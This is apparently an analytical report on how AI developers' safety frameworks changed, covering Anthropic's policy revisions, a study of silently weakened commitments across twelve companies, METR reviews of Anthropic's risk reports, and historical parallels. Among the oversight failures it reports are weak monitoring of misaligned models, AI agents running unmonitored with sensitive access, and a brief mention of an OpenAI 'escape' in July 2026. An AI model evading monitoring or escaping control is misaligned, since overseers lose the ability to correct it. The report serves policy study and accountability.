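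Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that they were more likely to get one by finding a way around the safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees were capable of theft. The point about employees is the weakest, because one thief is enough if the stolen copy ends up on the internet. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed its security standard just as it had to meet it, much as Lehman raised its risk limits when it reached them. But Anthropic disclosed the change, and there is no public sign that it removed any existing security measure.

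### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans are fairly modest. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

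The policy is weaker because several harder measures have moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. They include security at roughly the level that RAND, an American research organisation, calls SL4, which would protect a model's weights from hackers working for a state. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but can't commit to following them on its own.

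The conditions for a pause changed as well. Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions widened in the earlier versions.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Its safeguards aren't ready for the next level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Its safeguards aren't adequate for a threshold | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
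| February 2026, if Anthropic is ahead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | It no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| February 2026, if competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Its own safeguards are as good as theirs |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. In version 3.0, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

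The two new conditions don't cover what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait in that situation, or when it can't tell how careful a competitor is. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

Even a clear lead may not give Anthropic enough time to make a model safe. If it is six months ahead of everyone else and needs nine months for the safety work, it has to wait at first, but it may release the model with the work unfinished once a competitor has nearly caught up.

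Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker requirements and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind. OpenAI's clause on careless competitors still follows the older pattern.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. A model would have crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company would then have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of that. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and so did much of the work that the rule would have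 required.

Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed only as something to keep assessing. It does not explain why.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026, and version 3.4 appears to be the latest. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its conditions don't cover. This adds little, because any company is free to stop its own work.

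Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of the company's new risk assessments. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to show the fully unredacted risk assessments to all staff with ordinary clearance, though at least 200 employees must still see them. Anthropic said that it was growing and needed to share its most sensitive information with fewer people. The change matters because the company relies partly on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, although 200 is still a large group.

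Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.1, a model could cross it if progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Under version 3.4, this doubling isn't enough if overall progress is steady or slowing. The change is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

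### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the old approach. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that passes such tests may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available.

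Governments had also moved slowly. Several jurisdictions now require companies to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic thought safety had made little progress in American federal politics, where competitiveness and growth took priority.

Finally, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND has described SL5, its strictest level of security, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said it chose not to because that would undermine the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for this, because easier definitions would have attracted much less criticism.

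These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy changed its doctrine as well as its commitments. The old policy was about whether Anthropic's own models were acceptably safe, while the new one is about the total risk from all developers' models. A company can think that total is too high and still continue developing models. Anthropic didn't think the threat had shrunk, and changed the policy partly because the thresholds hadn't worked well.

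Commercial interest is harder to rule out. A company that thinks the world is safer with it at the frontier also makes more money there. By November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make Anthropic's argument, and if they all rely on it, none of them will stop developing frontier AI.

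Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in a post. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argues that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it, which could mislead everyone about the danger.

The incentive to misjudge the evidence is a real problem, and Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 shows how it could arise. But it isn't by itself a reason to remove the consequence of crossing the threshold, because Anthropic could instead have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed it.

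### Was the promise ever a constraint?

A promise that gives way to competition may never have been a constraint, and the policy's exceptions support this view. From October 2024, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would pause, and there is no public sign that it ever paused under the old policy.

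But the policy does seem to have changed what Anthropic built. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Amodei says they block so much harmless biology that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. The old policy probably did constrain Anthropic when following it meant losing some business, but it was much less likely to hold if Anthropic would fall behind its competitors.

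In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke commitments that many people had relied on for important decisions. The exception to the pause commitment was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that commitment could reasonably feel misled, even if a careful reader would have found the exception.

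Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it was better for Anthropic to weaken its commitment openly than to leave in place a promise with an exception it would use when the promise mattered, because using the exception would have pushed the company to argue that its models added little to the danger. But they also think a pause would have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic was serious about the risk, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release will get much less attention.

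They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and in March they thought it was doing too little. Amodei has since argued publicly that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models. But Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the bill would make it enormously hard for federal officials to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

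### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic released version 3.0 in February, the same month as a public clash with the Pentagon, and any link between the two is disputed. The timing is the main evidence that the rewrite was a concession to the Pentagon. Anthropic's stated reasons include an "anti-regulatory political climate" but not the dispute. Amodei cites that month's events as an example of Anthropic taking a stand that could have seriously damaged its future, which does not fit well with the claim that it gave in. A rewrite of this length also probably took months. One guess is that a hostile government made Anthropic more pessimistic about regulation.

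### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

To replace some of what it had removed, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it grades itself against. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. The goals aren't binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

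By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is fairly easy, and it will take longer to find out whether the projects make the model weights harder to steal.

Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report it has to estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

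The policy requires outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it largely controls when this rule applies. Since version 3.2, it must also arrange a review whenever the Trust asks for one, though that review can be private. Anthropic has invited outside reviewers before the policy required it to.

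Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so much of the Responsible Scaling Policy may be voluntary. Calvin objects that the compliance framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both documents, saying they give the company the flexibility it needs.

The reports have already revealed problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue the wrong goals) from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and was less confident than before about automated research because its best tests had become too easy. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses including one in which AI agents with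 access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

### Did the protection itself get weaker?

Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's commitment to add stronger safeguards later, but according to Williams and Freund, it did not lower any existing ones.

The classifier gap shows that the protection had been weaker than Anthropic believed, but the policy rewrite can't have caused it. The gap lasted eleven months and came to light in August 2026, so it must have begun by September 2025, despite the strict written commitment in the old policy, which was still in force.

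Anthropic has also slowed down since it dropped the promise. It had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, to make them generally available. Until then, only a limited group of partners could use them, for cyberdefence. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of the delay. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

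The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. But its new policy doesn't explain the delay, because the policy no longer covers cyberattacks. Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors at the time, so the delay doesn't show what it would do in the harder case, when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

### Coxon's resignation

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation drew a surge of public attention, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi calls Coxon the most famous of a growing group of AI company employees who have quit in protest.

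Coxon's warning deserves attention because Coxon worked at the company and gave up the job. But it is limited evidence about the policy, because it is a general judgement on two companies and doesn't identify a safeguard that Anthropic cut. Some people who stayed share much of the worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but thought current models posed little risk.

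On 12 September, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In October he answered Calvin's broader criticism with a list of costly decisions, including the Mythos delay, the strict biology classifiers and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He admitted some mistakes but said he was proud of the overall record. The list shows that Anthropic often makes sacrifices for things it believes in, but it doesn't fully answer Coxon, who could agree with every item and still think the company was moving too fast.

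### METR's reviews

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's practice comes from METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. METR examined Anthropic's first Risk Report and found in May 2026 that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. However, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling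 out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This should worry anyone who relies on the policy, because limited ability stops being a protection as models improve. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

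Reviewers now have better terms. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get "employee-like" access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI promised similar access but hasn't fully provided it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) argues that the arrangement is still far less independent than bank supervision. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR's access depends on company policy.

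A separate METR investigation, published on 5 November, raised the question of whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

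Both sides can find support in a range that wide, which is the ambiguity Anthropic had complained about in February. If a model has crossed the full threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. The conditions for delay could also come into force, but only if Anthropic had a clear lead or could show that its competitors were careful.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood under its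 Responsible Scaling Policy.

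## How the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers changed between versions

Anthropic published about 14,000 words to explain its February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, but even a careful reader of that explanation would have missed many of the changes. For example, the company did not say that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of model abilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic ones.

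In *Silent Revision*, written in September 2026, Zhu measured how common such omissions are across the industry. When developers changed their existing commitments, they mostly weakened them, and people who read only the companies' own accounts often couldn't tell.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks, related policy documents, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had never issued a second labelled version, so the findings about revisions come from the other seven companies, which had made 19 in total. The main results come from 12 of these revisions.

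The unit of analysis is a commitment, meaning any statement that commits a company to a practice, however weakly. Even "we may test" counts. For each revision, Zhu matched every commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, then looked for commitments that appeared only in the new version. Zhu classified each of the resulting 710 entries as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

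Zhu then asked what a reader would learn about each material change from the company's own account of the revision alone. A change is announced if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

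The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The share of unannounced changes is 57 per cent (24 of 42) if the partly announced ones are included, and 24 per cent (10 of 42) if they are not.

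The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor is careless counts as an announced change, because OpenAI listed it in the change log. One unannounced change is that OpenAI dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and this difference is not among the log's twelve items.

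### What the companies changed

The table gives Zhu's counts. The column for weakened commitments includes removed and relocated ones.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
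| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The companies materially changed 306 of the 536 commitments in the old versions, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those 306, or 75 per cent. A commitment was therefore about as likely to be weakened, removed or relocated as to stay materially unchanged. No single company accounts for the 75 per cent figure, since leaving each out in turn gives between 67 and 78 per cent. Counting relocations as losses hardly affects the share, because there were only eight. Leaving out the 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others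 lowers the share to 70 per cent.

Meta and Google DeepMind are the main exceptions. In April 2026, Meta added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more existing ones than it weakened. Google DeepMind strengthened ten and weakened six in the same month, when it introduced lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. xAI also strengthened three of the four existing commitments it changed in December 2025.

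The 75 per cent figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added, so a reader who sees only that figure would wrongly conclude that the frameworks have mostly been shrinking. If every addition counts as a gain, the companies weakened 230 commitments and strengthened or added about 250. This count is probably too generous, because an addition can be as weak as "we may consider". Some additions may also only restate legal duties, since Meta's revision came three months after California's law took effect.

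The two large revisions closest to a declared change of strategy were also the most one-sided. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it changed in April 2025, a month after saying that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. Anthropic weakened 56 of the 60 it changed in version 3.0. This is only weak evidence that changes of doctrine cause cuts, because Anthropic also weakened 47 of the 57 it changed in October 2024, when its basic strategy stayed the same.

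### Numbers and firm promises that disappeared

Companies often removed a number from a threshold when they revised it. In February 2025, a model would reach Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September the company changed this to if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

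Zhu's rules normally exclude changes to illustrative examples, so it is debatable whether removing "e.g. 2x" is material. The other edits are more clearly material. "Historical rates" could mean almost any period. Without "can", a model seems to reach the threshold only after somebody has used it to speed up research, although capability thresholds are meant to prompt action before the danger arrives.

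METR's researchers estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company in that position would find it harder to argue that it was below a threshold of "2x" than below a threshold that gave no number.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced this revision in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. Zhu counts the change as partly announced, because readers learned that the definitions had changed but not that this definition had become vaguer.

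The same revision added a protection against harmful manipulation by setting a threshold for it, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Previously, it had reviewed models that reached a threshold only before releasing them outside the company.

Other changes made commitments optional or removed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions each from Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind had said that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, as testing and its understanding of threats progressed. It now says that it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to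 having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the August version left out. In between, the company had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI had published those thresholds only as a draft, however.

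In June 2026 xAI dropped another numerical limit. It had previously committed to releasing a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. It replaced this limit with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable. The old limit was not very demanding, but outsiders could check whether xAI met it.

Meta's best-known change is less clear-cut. For models at the high risk level, Meta wrote "do not release" in its 2025 framework and "deploy with mitigations" in its 2026 framework. But the old framework also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, while the new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu marks the change as going in both directions and counts it as weakened under the general rule. Meta states the change plainly in its change log.

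### How much readers could learn

In the eight revisions that companies explained, 252 of the 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) were silent on the lenient reading. The difference, about a third of all changes, consists of changes that companies partly announced by naming a topic without saying what had changed.

These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent. The rates are lower for a reader who only wants to know which sections of a framework changed, with 49 per cent of changes silent on the strict reading and 20 per cent on the lenient one.

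Some of the unmentioned changes were important. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic did not mention this in its account of the revision. Until 2026 it kept a narrower promise to pause training over security, but it had already loosened part of the commitment that later drew much attention.

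Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of these replacements only corrected typing errors or broken text, but Meta made two material changes this way in early 2025. One narrowed the framework to models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, leaving out those that match them. As a result, copies of Meta's framework labelled "version 1.1" could contain different commitments depending on when they were downloaded.

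Longer explanations did not help readers much. Zhu argues, on thin evidence, that itemised lists help more. The rate did tend to be lower when a company listed more items. Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which listed 6 items for 21 changes and had a strict rate of 86 per cent, with OpenAI, which listed 12 items for 42 changes and had a strict rate of 57 per cent. Both companies listed two items for every seven changes, so something other than the number of items per change must explain the difference, perhaps how specific the items were.

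A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works better than a written summary. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu tested the redline for version 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two on a strict reading. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether a commitment has become weaker.

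### Decoupling or structural secrecy?

On the strict reading, companies made 70 per cent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which strengthened the framework on balance. The company clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

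Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains why many changes were only partly announced, since staff describe a revision by theme and lose sight of individual commitments. But Zhu thinks decoupling better explains the gap in visibility between weakenings and strengthenings, because only decoupling would make weakenings less visible.

The argument is reasonable, but the data support it less firmly than the headline figures suggest. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, because companies left 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings unmentioned. The difference was mainly in how clearly they described the changes they did mention. Google DeepMind, for example, called its definitions "sharpened".

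New commitments are also a problem for the theory. A company trying to look good should be especially keen to advertise them, but 62 per cent of additions counted as silent on the strict reading. That is closer to the figure for weakenings than for strengthenings. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI. Decoupling may well explain some of the vagueness, but much of the record looks like the result of people writing short summaries of long documents.

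### How reliable are the counts?

Claude models did much of the coding. One made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. The same model then repeated the coding in further runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any run differed from the existing codes. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, so coders from another company would have been a useful check.

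The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. On a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes on announcements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings comes from that distinction.

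The lenient rate was especially sensitive to judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore much more reliable than any precise estimate of how many changes companies left out of their accounts.

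Every change counts equally, so Anthropic dropping its promise to pause and Microsoft reviewing its framework once a year instead of twice each count as one weakening. The 75 per cent figure therefore can't show how much protection the public lost, or whether the additions made up for it.

### What companies do in practice

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on how much it commits its company to, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for wording like "we may consider" than for a firm promise. They warn that a framework's score can fall while the company's safeguards improve, or rise while they get worse.

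The scores were low. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18, xAI and Nvidia each got 16, Magic got 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A company that adopted the best existing version of every commitment would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised a good deal more by copying others. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which preceded the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write G42's framework.

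These scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it ignored them, and a careful company with a short document would score badly. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Rankings also change when assessors look beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considered other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

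Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five". Companies outside this group had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have found good practices that the five could copy. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can also promise strict measures easily, because it doesn't expect to need them soon.

Some researchers have tried to measure practice more directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government. Fifteen got credit for tools that identify content made with their own systems, but only five for reporting safety evaluations. Companies that had signed early tended to score higher. Bengio and colleagues cite similar findings, in which companies did worst at protecting model weights from theft. They also cite an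 analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls worked.

None of these measures links a cut in safety work to a dated change of strategy. The White House scores cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether a company did less after its strategy changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Zhu cites, follows companies over time and found that they became less open after an early improvement, but a company can disclose less without weakening its protections.

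Staff numbers and testing time would be better evidence if companies published them for the months before and after a revision. The closest example in the cases so far is Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff roughly halved in 2024, but it predates OpenAI's new framework by several months.

### The legal duties on revision

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the large developers it covers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to justify any material modification within 30 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law doesn't specify whether leaving a weakened promise out of a summary would count as misleading.

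Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe other steps taken to follow their framework. This requirement could reveal more about developers' practice than the rules on revision do. But the state defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, it covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and only if a model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon.

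The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further on paper. It requires every update to include a change log describing how and why the framework changed. Companies that sign also agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. In each assessment, they must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days.

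The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The public is also entitled to less information than the AI Office is. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary".

The strict rate of silence rose from 60 per cent for the three explained revisions before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 to 67 per cent for the five after it. The lenient rate rose from 23 to 35 per cent. But the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which had not revised their frameworks before. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent. Zhu rightly makes no claim about what caused these changes.

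It is too early to judge the European rules, because every revision that Zhu compared came out before the European Commission could start enforcing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement could begin.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 looks like an early test for California. It contained 44 material changes, including the loss of the limit on dishonesty, and Zhu found no account of it. xAI may have decided that the revision wasn't a material modification, which the law leaves undefined, or published a justification that Zhu missed. Still, replacing a measurable limit with a general promise seems like exactly the kind of change that the law's authors wanted companies to justify.

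Legal minimums can also lead a company to do less. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its change log that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both California and the EU Code set a yearly minimum, so Microsoft could have kept its stricter schedule.

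Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, because staff already have both versions, and it would supply details that a general justification can omit. Companies would still decide what counts as material, so someone outside the company would need to check the list against the text. The AI Office already receives the documents it would need for this. Members of the public can't always make the same check, because some earlier versions are no longer available. Anthropic lists four versions of its separate compliance framework but had withdrawn the first three by the time of Zhu's study.

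## Organisational and incentive factors behind the cuts

In each case, people with authority over a protection weakened it around the time their strategy changed. Each cut has at least one plausible explanation besides the change in strategy.

| Case | Old doctrine | New doctrine | What went | Strongest rival explanation | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air and missile defence | Limit deaths if deterrence fails | Deter attack by threatening retaliation | Anti-aircraft batteries, interceptor squadrons, Safeguard | Tight budgets; Safeguard's technical weakness | For missile defence, new research from 1983 and leaving the treaty in 2002 |
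| Army Chemical Corps | Answer germs and gas in kind | No germ weapons; gas only in retaliation | The Corps's school, and nearly the Corps | The Army's shrinkage after Vietnam | Soviet equipment captured in 1973 |
| Swedish civil defence | Defend the country against invasion | Small forces for operations abroad | Stockpiles, shelter building, war planning | A more distant Russia | Russia's attacks on Ukraine |
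| NASA's Shuttle | A test vehicle that needs close checking | An "operational", later "mature", vehicle | Safety staff, fault reports, inspections | Budget cuts | Two accidents, in part |
| Lehman Brothers | Sell loans on to investors | Keep more assets | Enforcement of risk limits | Optimism about markets | Nothing before the bankruptcy |
| OpenAI | Prepare for a sudden leap to AGI | Release models gradually and learn | Separate safety teams, parts of its framework | The 2023 struggle over control | The July 2026 escape, in part |
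| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Limit total risk while staying at the frontier | The promise to pause | Commercial interest | Nothing so far |

Some features of protective work make it easy to cut under almost any strategy. Economists and political scientists have studied several of them, mostly in research that was not about armies or AI companies.

### Success that nobody sees

Suppose a company can save $10 million a year by cutting fire protection at a refinery, but the cut raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion fire from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The expected loss then rises by $20 million a year, twice what the company saves. But the chance of going three years without a fire falls only from 97 per cent to 91 per cent (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). A manager who makes the cut and moves on after three years will very probably have saved $30 million without a fire.

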